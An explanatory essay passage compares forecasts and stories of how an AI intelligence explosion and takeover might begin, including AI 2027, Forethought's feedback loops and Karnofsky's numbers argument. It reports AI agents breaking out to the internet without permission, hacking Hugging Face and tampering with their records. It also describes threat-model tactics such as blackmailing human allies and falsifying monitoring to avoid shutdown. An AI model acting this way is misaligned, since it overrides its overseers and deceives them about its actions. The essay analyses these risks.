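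The authors are much less confident about 2027 than about the earlier part of the story, where they mostly extended existing trends. They think the AI could plausibly go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything up to five times faster or slower than in the story, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years instead of one year. Five years would give governments and rival companies time to do much that the story leaves out. They also concede that the story would be more hopeful if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in readable English, as Sable does in the video.

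### A hundred million automated researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument for the acceleration in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expects AI companies to have tens of millions of advanced chips by 2027. He assumes a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens, or word fragments, a minute, so the chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers. That is more than 100,000 times as many as the few hundred at a leading laboratory.

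At the time, better algorithms were making AI about three times as efficient each year. A decade of progress at that rate would multiply efficiency by 100,000. Aschenbrenner compares the resulting gain in ability to the gap between a preschooler and a smart high school student, and thinks that automated researchers could achieve it in a year or less.

Aschenbrenner assumes that a vastly larger workforce would make progress only about ten times faster, mainly because the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the human ones did. To achieve even that, they would have to use the same chips at least ten times more effectively. He finds it hard to believe that they couldn't. People at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments better would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Automated researchers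 could also test many ideas on small models before trying them on large ones.

The counterargument he finds most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why, if more research effort speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. One possible reason is that academics mostly lack the laboratories' chips, but that would also support the view that chips limit progress more than people do. The automated researchers would at least have the laboratory's chips, so the comparison with academics doesn't show how much they could do with them.

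*AI 2027* assumes a much better return on labour than Aschenbrenner does. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4, running at fifty times human speed, do the work of about 15 million people and make algorithmic research fifty times faster. Aschenbrenner estimates that the equivalent of 100 million people would make it ten times faster, though he calls this conservative. Each copy of Agent-4 is also better at AI research than any human, which could justify some of the difference. Nobody has data on a research workforce close to either size.

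Aschenbrenner also describes a slower path. If the last tenth of a researcher's job is especially hard to automate, rough versions of the automated researcher might appear in 2026 or 2027, with the tenfold speed-up following in 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. The chapter has dates and quantities but hardly any plot. It has no invented company, and the argument doesn't depend on which laboratory automates its research first.

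### Software first, factories last

In both Aschenbrenner's account and *AI 2027*, better software drives the explosion. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill considered what would happen if software alone weren't enough. Their paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops, each with its own delay.

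- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI. Training a leading model takes about three months, though smaller improvements to an existing model can take much less.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of better chips, which takes many months.
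- In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of building and running the chip factories, including mining the raw materials. A new factory takes years to build.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect companies to automate software research first, then chip engineering, then chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies can collect all the data they need by watching their own staff. Chip engineers often learn their craft from older colleagues at other companies, so there is much less data to train an AI on. Chip production has to wait for capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

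If the software loop is strong enough by itself, an intelligence explosion could begin suddenly inside one company. That company would probably be American, since most AI chips are in the United States, and it might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. If AI must improve chip technology as well, the start would be less sudden, and firms and governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence because the chip industry depends on them. If the explosion also needs more factories, it would start even less suddenly and involve many more countries. China and the Gulf states could then play a large part, because they can build industry quickly. Factories are much harder to hide than software, so outsiders would have a better chance of seeing this kind of explosion coming.

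Forethought puts the odds that progress would keep accelerating after full automation at roughly 50% with software improvements alone, 75% with better chip technology added, and 90% with increased chip production as well. These odds leave aside human obstacles such as regulation. If the first figure is right, a company like OpenBrain is about as likely as not to get an initial boost from automating its research and then slow down. Even if it slowed down, an explosion could still come later. Forethought estimates that better software could multiply the effective computing power behind AI by about a trillion before reaching physical limits. Better chips could multiply that by another million, and more factories on Earth by a further 100,000.

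Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill sketch three ways an intelligence explosion might unfold. In the gradual scenario, improving software and chip technology isn't enough, and the explosion needs a third feedback loop, chip production. It starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, then becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly until AI is about a thousand times more efficient, then slows down, and further progress has to wait for chips. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a million times over in months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking before progress can stall. They observe that strategists have paid little attention to the gradual and bumpy scenarios. This may be partly because years of factory building would make a much duller story than a crisis in one company.

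### An explosion without a plot

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) made the case for this kind of explosion without telling a story. Its more than twenty authors include Davidson, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper considers an acceleration that would compress years of advances into months or less, and concentrates on software improvements made by an automated research workforce.

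Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce from present-day figures. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, a range that includes Aschenbrenner's 100 million. They also assume that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about the same to run as today's systems.

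They then consider what could hold progress back, including that useful ideas get harder to find. They calculate from historical data on this effect that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, assuming no other bottleneck appears. The data are weak, though, and for two of the three research fields they cover, the margin of error includes the possibility that progress fades.

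The evidence about chips is mixed. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that a software explosion can't happen. Training data could also run short, especially in fields such as biology, where AI can't quickly check its own answers. Some research tasks may resist automation, and there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Chan and colleagues conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion exists and fits the evidence so far. This is a claim about what is possible, and the closest they come to a forecast is reporting that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

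The paper has no invented company and no sequence of events. Chan and colleagues cite *AI 2027* in an endnote to that extrapolation. They also recommend that countries run war games about an intelligence explosion, and cite a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project as one example. They use stories for practice and leave them out of the argument. This makes the argument easier to check, because a critic can dispute the estimate for chips without deciding whether a whistleblower would call a newspaper. But the paper gives much less sense of how the dangers would interact.

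Chan and colleagues do discuss those dangers. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, for instance, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Like Ord, they worry that a country might turn a small lead into a decisive military advantage. To illustrate loss of control, they cite an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to do separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They then tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

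This small break came before the acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. In *AI 2027*, the order is reversed, and the first AI that seriously works against its makers also makes research fifty times faster.

### Beginnings that nobody could date

Some researchers expect no identifiable beginning. *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the standard argument for a gradual takeoff. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. People will use the mediocre one because it is still useful, and its effects will arrive before the great one does. The essay counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete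 four-year period before the first single year in which it doubles. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be a dramatic change.

The takeoff in *AI 2027* looks gradual from inside OpenBrain but sudden from outside. Within the company, research speeds up in steps, with no obvious first day. A historian could date the start to the training of Agent-1, which the company hopes will set off an intelligence explosion, to the June 2027 chapter titled "Self-improving AI", or to August, when the White House finally grasps what is happening. For the rest of the world, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, well before the economy has had four years in which to double, so Christiano's test would almost certainly classify the takeoff as fast.

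People already disagree about whether the process has begun. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that when researchers use AI to speed up their own work, some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see a useful tool like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. More facts about today's tools may not settle this, because the two groups mostly disagree about what will come next. Chan and colleagues want governments to detect the onset by tracking the share of research done by AI and how quickly algorithms improve, but they leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work.

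A gradual takeoff could also result from policy. In July 2026, Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and others published a plan to slow AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a deal among the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Larsen wants the path to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of the single year he fears it would otherwise take. Christiano expected small steps because technology usually develops that way, but Larsen thinks governments would have to enforce them. The AI Futures Project still seems to consider the fast version likely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update that the project published in November 2026, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

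The table compares the usual answers in the two families of stories.

| Question | Single-system stories | Company stories |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the loop? | A program that can improve itself, or an unexpected jump during training | A company's decision to use AI for AI research |
| Where does it happen? | In one project, and then often on stolen computers | In one company's data centres, and perhaps later in chip firms and factories in many countries |
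| How fast does it go? | Usually hours to weeks for the decisive steps | Months to a few years if software is enough, and longer if the explosion needs new factories |
| What happens outside first? | Often an act by the AI itself, such as an escape or a theft | New products, lost jobs and espionage |
| When do humans notice? | Usually too late, if at all | The staff watch from the start but lose track, and the public finds out later |

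## The view that the beginning cannot be predicted and the story only illustrates

Yudkowsky and Soares do not present most of the details of the Sable story as predictions, but they are close to certain about how such a story ends. People usually become confident of a conclusion by becoming confident of the steps that lead to it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can know the steps in this case. They defend their confidence with an argument about minds smarter than our own, which goes back to a problem in writing science fiction.

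### Knowing the result but not the moves

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge never wrote his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than our own faces this problem. He thought that once such intelligences exist, extrapolation will fail and the world will pass beyond human understanding.

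Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI in Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Its page *Vingean uncertainty* accepts Vinge's problem but not his conclusion that we can know nothing. The page uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when its programmers built something that played better than they did, they lost the ability to foresee its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

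Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence is better than people at finding actions that get it what it wants.
2. It will therefore often choose actions that people would not have found.
3. Anyone who could predict its actions exactly could take the same actions and do just as well, so less capable people can't predict them.
4. It picks its actions for their results. People who know what it wants can therefore predict roughly where things will end up, much as a novice can predict losing to a chess engine without foreseeing its moves.
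5. If it wants something that people would try to prevent, people should expect to lose, even though nobody can describe how.

Arbital uses a thought experiment to argue that someone can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, its human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, plays by choosing moves at random according to the opponent's probabilities. On any single turn, the opponent assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, he has probably missed something, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

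This is a problem for forecasting a superintelligence by listing its likely actions and working forward from them, because that method forecasts RandomBlue instead. Arbital acknowledges that the argument has a limit, since no amount of intelligence produces a surprise in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their book with a more general version of the same idea, a distinction between hard calls and easy calls. Predicting next week's lottery numbers is a hard call, but predicting that a particular ticket will almost certainly lose is an easy one. They say that half of physics is like this, because "we know where almost all paths lead" even when we can't calculate which one a system will take. The blogger Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, calls this a great starting point but complains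 that the comparison to physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. The complaint seems fair, because physicists can count the paths, or at least have tested their theories on many systems, and nobody has done either for superintelligence.

### Why tell a story at all

If a writer predicts only the end and leaves the middle blank, listeners fill it with whatever they already associate with AI. The storytellers think these default pictures are badly wrong. Yudkowsky's *Anti-FAQ* was aimed at readers who imagined a superintelligence trading stocks for a bank, or who mainly wondered what it would do to wages. He compared the question about wages to asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect US-China trade. Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes the blog Cold Takes, found that people instinctively think of humans misusing AI, and that the idea of AI itself fighting humanity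 strikes them as comical. Bensinger's wish in 2013 for a story that would change readers' expectations came from the same worry.

A story can also show how a program could hurt people, since one workable route is enough to show that it could. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing, because readers could see many different routes lead to the same outcome. The book had no room for that many. The video version of Sable's story changes several details and keeps the conclusion, but this is weak evidence that the conclusion does not depend on those details, because the video's makers had already chosen the ending.

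Yudkowsky and Soares also shaped their example so that readers could understand it. They ask readers to imagine describing today's world to someone in 1925, when most people had never driven a car or listened to a radio. Before you could explain social media or obesity, you would have to change that person's whole picture of life, and an accurate story about the future would be hard for readers today to understand for the same reason. They therefore gave Sable an expansion that they describe, in the questions and answers on their website, as "especially slow and comprehensible". There they also call the ending "our actual best guess" about what is physically possible, which is closer to a forecast, though of the limits of technology rather than of events.

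### What self-improvement was supposed to prove

If the stories are only examples, the argument should still hold with something else in place of the seed AI. Soares and Bensinger claimed that it does in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (June 2022), a reply to people at OpenAI and elsewhere who took MIRI's long interest in self-improvement as a sign of poor judgement. According to the post, the "weighty conclusion" was that "sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust", not "expect seed AI".

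Soares and Bensinger explain the old emphasis on self-improvement by describing MIRI's opponents around 2008. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing at its usual rate even after AI began to contribute to the research. On their account, Hanson held that human power lies in shared culture, so a superintelligence couldn't outstrip the rest of humanity. Most other people ignored the subject or assumed that AI would never get far above the human level. Self-improvement was a simple way to show all of them that it could. Soares and Bensinger think AI has since gone further than the argument required, because AlphaZero far surpassed human Go players without redesigning itself. This example gives them only limited support, since Go, like chess, is a closed game.

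The post also concedes that seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's top guess before neural networks took over the field. In 2003 no method worked well, and it was reasonable to suppose that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. A small, clean seed AI would then have been the obvious next step. Instead, people got a lot of intelligence out of relatively brute-force methods while understanding very little of it. Soares and Bensinger accept that MIRI was slow to see how far these methods might go. Soares remembers that in January 2015 he gave deep learning a 10–40% chance of going all the way. They now think people may stumble into building an AI that can do drastic things before it has improved itself much. Its mind might be such a mess that it works out how to kill everyone with nanotechnology before it works out how to redesign itself.

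This removes the opening of the older stories. The break could come before the acceleration, and the only part of the protein story left is the claim that AI ends up far ahead of people. If the story was only ever an example, losing the rest doesn't matter. But a later review of the post disputes that it was only an example. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had intended to build a seed AI itself, and Yudkowsky jokingly described it in a 2011 debate as an institute for "Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". An organisation that plans to build something presumably expects that it can be first. So the seed AI seems to have begun partly as a forecast and later become an illustration.

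A commenter on the post wrote that MIRI had never seemed, in its writing, to treat self-improvement as a mere lower bound. The commenter expected AI to become good at AI research at about the same time as it became good at other work, so by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would probably be producing about $1 trillion a year of value elsewhere. Soares replied that he didn't expect the world to be that ordinary, but that self-improvement wasn't the reason. He expects sudden thresholds, like whatever humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, and he guessed that he and Yudkowsky had at some point confused these with the threshold for self-improvement. His expectation of suddenness is still a substantial claim about how an intelligence explosion would begin.

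### Where chess is a poor guide

A novice playing a chess engine knows the rules, the engine's goal, and that the engine plays better. With AI, people dispute all three. A review of the book in Lawfare, a magazine on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers intend, whether an AI with other aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

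Deep Blue's programmers built it to win, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that nobody can predict what a mature AI will want. Arbital gives a partial answer. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, one can guess that a superintelligence would seek energy and materials for almost any goal it might have. But this doesn't establish how much it would seek, or that it would fight people to get them.

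The engine's superiority is also limited to chess. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AI has succeeded in fields with a definite goal and a suitable set of data, and that scientific discovery has neither. This distinction is less clear now that AI systems do research tasks that last for hours, but inventing a new technology and building it unobserved is still far beyond those tasks. Chess players also start with equal pieces. Even the best player alive can't win with a lone king, and people would own the power stations, the factories and the armies at the start of a contest with AI.

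Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes another advantage the novice has. He can't imagine everything the engine might do on the board, but he can be sure it won't knock the board over. An AI acting in the real world has no such limit. It might use a weakness in computers or people that nobody had thought of as a possible move. This makes its actions even harder to predict, as the argument says. But it also makes the outcome less certain than in chess, because nobody can check that a winning move exists without knowing which moves are possible.

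Luck can also defeat a plan. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* analyzes an idealized game in which a ball bounces between three round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk, and a superintelligence could predict the ball's path no better than anyone else. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has real limits but doubts that they greatly limit what AI could do. That is plausible for an AI that can correct its course. But an AI that relies on correcting its mistakes must be able to make some without people noticing and shutting it down.

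The largest gap in the argument from Deep Blue, as applied to how an intelligence explosion begins, is that it holds only once an AI is the stronger player. Through most of the acceleration in the company stories, the important decisions are still made by executives, engineers, officials and AI systems that people can follow. Their behaviour is hard to predict for ordinary reasons, and Yudkowsky and Soares say as much when they compare the order of future breakthroughs to the weather a month from now. But forecasters do make some headway with ordinary uncertainty, and Vinge's point doesn't rule that out.

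### An argument from numbers

Karnofsky avoided several of these problems by not assuming superintelligence. His 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, considers AIs that are no smarter than people. He also sets aside why they would attack, and asks the reader to suppose that, for some weird reason, humans keep designing AIs that band together to overthrow them.

Karnofsky then estimates how many AIs there would be, using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains the first AI that can do anything a remote worker can do. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money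 to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on the same computers. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an equally large and fast-growing group of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even without knowing how the group planned to do it.

Karnofsky's story has hardly any plot. Because the AIs have roughly human abilities, Vinge's problem doesn't arise, and readers can judge what they might do from what large groups of people have done. Karnofsky also explains where the AIs would get their resources, which the chess comparison leaves out. The weak spot is that he assumes from the start that several hundred million AIs would coordinate, and they are a single opponent only if they do. His initial numbers may also be high. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is 20 million AI workers,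 well under 1% of the working-age population. With so few, the argument would depend much more on later growth.

Readers also ask "but how?" about Karnofsky's argument, which rests on the number of AIs. The obvious objection is that people could switch off the servers, and he answers it in an appendix. The AIs might recruit human allies through promises or blackmail and have them rent property and servers. Or they might falsify what a company sees, so that its machines appear to be doing their normal work. Either way, the AIs would have a headquarters safe from shutdown. He calls these scenarios "necessarily speculative" and offers them only as examples. His claim is that nobody should rely on any particular way of stopping so many AIs.

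### Whether anything could count against it

A critic who shows that diamond nanomachines won't work on the proposed schedule may be told that the nanomachines were only an example. The reply is frustrating but logically correct. As titotal acknowledged, refuting one route doesn't refute the claim that some route exists. Many readers are less careful, despite Yudkowsky and Soares's disclaimers. A vivid example gives them something to attack, and when it is refuted they naturally feel that the broader claim has been refuted too.

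Storytellers can use this reply only so often. If several examples fail for unrelated reasons, another may still work, but if they all fail for the same reason, that reason probably also applies to examples nobody has described yet. For instance, if every route to physical power required years of laboratory work in places where people would notice, that would count against the general claim that AI could take over quickly and in secret, and replacing nanotechnology with a virus in the story would not help.

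In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is hard to answer because so much of it consists of parables. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and say its critics accuse it of work that will destroy the world. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it, and they don't think such a theory deserves belief. When today's AIs behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training would produce friendly behaviour whatever the AI's underlying aims. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. He might be, but they say nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

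The comparison leaves out that people have long experience of coworkers and none of superintelligences. A commenter on the essay argued that some dangerous behaviour can't appear until an AI is capable enough to carry it out, so its absence now is weak evidence. Others in the wider debate point out that if a theory of doom and a theory of safety both predict mostly helpful AIs until very late, today's helpful AIs aren't evidence for either. These points are reasonable, but they support the claim better than they support near-certainty about it. A claim that nobody can check in advance may still be true, but people should normally be less confident in it than in one that has passed some tests.

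Yudkowsky and Soares also invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful because critics have to say where they think the danger stops. But it can't settle the argument, because someone still has to judge which stories are realistic, and Yudkowsky and Soares do so using the same arguments their critics reject.

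In the 2022 post, Soares said that he had been offering since 2015 to state predictions in advance, and that critics rarely accepted. Under the same post, the commenter with the trillion-dollar estimate asked for forecasts of the next five years. Soares answered that his near-term expectations were spread quite widely, so he found it easier to predict the result of a specific experiment, once someone had described the set-up, than to say what the field would achieve. This fits his view that the path is a hard call. It also means that critics will have few chances to show that he is wrong before the end.

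Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which engineers will have many chances to find and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect AIs in this period to be like Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off and too weak to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if someone tries to enslave a brood of unfriendly dragons, it makes little difference how quickly they grow up, because the adults will roast him either way. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody has any data on dragons. The two sides disagree about whether the outcome depends on the path AI development takes. If engineers can learn enough from weaker systems to make later ones safe, the length of the early stages matters.

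## The view that the beginning should be forecast step by step

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the early stages matter a great deal, and that people can learn about them by trying to predict them in detail. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, calls its own task "impossible" and compares it to forecasting how a third world war would go. By autumn 2027 in the scenario, he and his co-authors are guessing what an AI more capable than the best humans would do. Like Yudkowsky, they compare this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They kept guessing because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they said only that such a system would somehow find a way to win.

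In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo distinguished scenario forecasts from fiction by their purpose. In most fiction, writers choose events to entertain or to win an argument. He says he chose the events of *AI 2027* because they were his best guess at what would happen. By this standard, the stories of Sable and Clippy are fiction, no matter how much research went into them.

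Readers can usually tell whether a scenario has dates, even though they can't see its author's purpose. When the forecasting group AI Impacts held a workshop on writing about the future, Kokotajlo and some others wrote timelines that started in the present. Many of the rest wrote something closer to a short story, such as one about a character's day in 2035 with her AI husband. Later events can show that a dated timeline was wrong, but it is much harder to say what would disprove a story like that.

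### One period at a time

The method works as a loop.

1. Describe the present, including the trends in AI's abilities, in spending and in computing power.
2. Ask what would most plausibly happen over the next few months, given everything written so far and what each company and government wants.
3. Write the answer down as definite events with dates.
4. Treat the end of that period as the new present, and repeat until the story ends.
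5. If a later step makes an earlier one look absurd, go back, change the earlier one, and rewrite what follows.

Kokotajlo's team first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each later period in turn until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending.

The case for the method rests largely on the fifth step. People can hold two incompatible beliefs for years if they never have to put them in one sequence. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the team's next scenario. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either country had an AI that could outperform human coders. While writing this, they realized that each side would need technology to check the other's compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added, earlier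 in the story, a crash programme to develop it. The change also affected their advice for the present, since somebody would have to start that programme soon.

Writing out a scenario can also raise questions nobody had thought to ask. While gaming out an earlier, unpublished scenario, Kokotajlo noticed that once one company starts an intelligence explosion, its rivals have a selfish reason to demand safety rules. In a war game for *AI 2027*, someone suggested using the AIs to invent a reliable lie detector. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, which would make a treaty much easier to agree on. In the same game, the president used the device to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors before then.

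These examples support the claim that the method helps people think, but they are much weaker evidence that it produces accurate forecasts. A story with its contradictions removed is still only one of a great many that could happen.

Choosing the most plausible event at every step doesn't guarantee the most probable story. Suppose event A has a 60% chance and event B has a 40% chance. After A, four continuations are equally likely, so each path through A has a 15% chance. After B, only one thing can follow, so the path through B has a 40% chance. A forecaster who takes the likelier event each time will choose A and end up with a 15% path. Starting over and exploring other branches, as Kokotajlo's team did, gives a forecaster some chance of noticing the more probable path.

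A long chain of likely events also leaves out the surprises that real events would probably contain. If a story has twenty steps and each has an 80% chance, we should expect about four of them not to happen. The blogger thezvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a scenario without any unlikely events "is itself even more unlikely".

### Making *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, an experienced competitive forecaster, worked on the scenario alone for the first couple of months before others joined. They sent a full draft to more than 100 people for comment in December 2024. The scenario took about five people more than half a year of full-time work.

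For 2025 and 2026, the team relied heavily on extending straight lines through past data on computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 they assumed that AI would be speeding up AI research, so they bent the lines upwards by an amount they had to estimate, as they explain in separate research supplements. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, a group called FutureSearch also made independent forecasts of the timelines, the takeoff and company revenues.

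When the draft reached the strangest parts of 2027, the team stopped writing and played war games. About 25 of these exercises informed the scenario. The team considered using one as the plot, but in the end only borrowed ideas from them. Unlike a trend line, a war game includes players who want different things and react to each other. But *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a participant's account of the exercise that grew out of the project, explains that AI abilities advance at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* while the players choose how their characters respond. A game with that rule can suggest how people might behave in an intelligence explosion, but not whether one would happen or how fast it would be.

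For politics, the team asked people at Washington think tanks and in Congress, and Kokotajlo summarized their answers as nobody knows. In an early draft, SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, succeeded. The real bill failed, and the published version has no meaningful regulation. JD Vance wins the 2028 election in the story, but Kokotajlo asks readers not to read much into this.

The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. The team credits him with "the fun parts of the story", and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says he can't take credit for the forecast itself. Both accounts agree that he changed only how the story was told. But in the finished prose, a guess about a president reads much like an extrapolated trend. The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios in general have this problem. The team notes that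 writing that the United States nationalizes AI "with 38% probability" would be awkward, so they put their doubts in footnotes and expandable boxes.

A long scenario is also hard to revise. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 in the story, partly because, Alexander admits, changing it would have been annoying.

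### The record of the 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo had used the same method once before. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. It took him perhaps two months of half-time work. He expected companies to spend over $100 million on training a single model, and the United States to restrict sales of AI chips to China. He also expected developers to get better answers by letting models write notes to themselves, a technique now known as chain of thought. Developers would then organize many model calls into what he called "bureaucracies", which resemble today's AI agents.

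Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but took this back in the next paragraph. The most careful assessment is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a reader called Jonny, who graded Kokotajlo's claims about the first three years.

| Year | Completely right | Partly right or ambiguous | Completely wrong | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
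| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |

(The last row adds up the yearly figures, because Jonny's own totals contain a small slip.)

This is a good result for an essay that offered only one possible course of events. Jonny rated every wrong claim as at least speculative when Kokotajlo made it, so Kokotajlo didn't miss anything that experts already agreed on. But the grading is rough, because Jonny spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Some claims, such as "the hype is building", are hard to score. Jonny thought the claim that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 was one of the worst, but a commenter thought it was completely right.

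Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He accepts that he expected new chip factories too soon. He also predicted far more AI propaganda than anyone has observed, and political groups splitting off into separate internets, each with its own AI. He thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research. He did better on 2026, which he had called the age of the AI assistant, although he underestimated how many people would be talking to chatbots by then.

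Collier asked how much this record should increase her trust in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more changes in technology, including new AI designs and the intelligence explosion itself.

There are reasons to lean towards the cautious end of that answer. The 2021 essay covers only the years before an explosion. Kokotajlo had meant to continue it until AI reached human-level general ability, but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, as he says in the introduction that Manuel copied. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would choose many of the next steps, and the steps would come much faster.

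The share of claims that were completely right also fell for later years, from seven of nine for 2022 to fewer than half for 2024. Jonny thought technical claims did better than claims about society. The later chapters of *AI 2027* depend heavily on how governments and companies react, which is the kind of forecast that seemed to do worse. The error about factories matters too, because if software couldn't sustain an explosion by itself, chip production would set the pace. Kokotajlo denies that he generally overestimates change in the physical world, and points out that the same essay predicted no self-driving cars.

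People noticed the essay partly because it turned out to be accurate. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of others could have written something as accurate in 2021, and admits that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. Few people wrote scenarios, so there is almost nothing to compare his with, and we can't tell from one good result whether it came from skill or luck. Still, the essay is evidence against the view that a detailed scenario must be worthless after a year or two.

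### Trying out policies in a scenario

The AI Futures Project also uses scenarios to test policies, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests.

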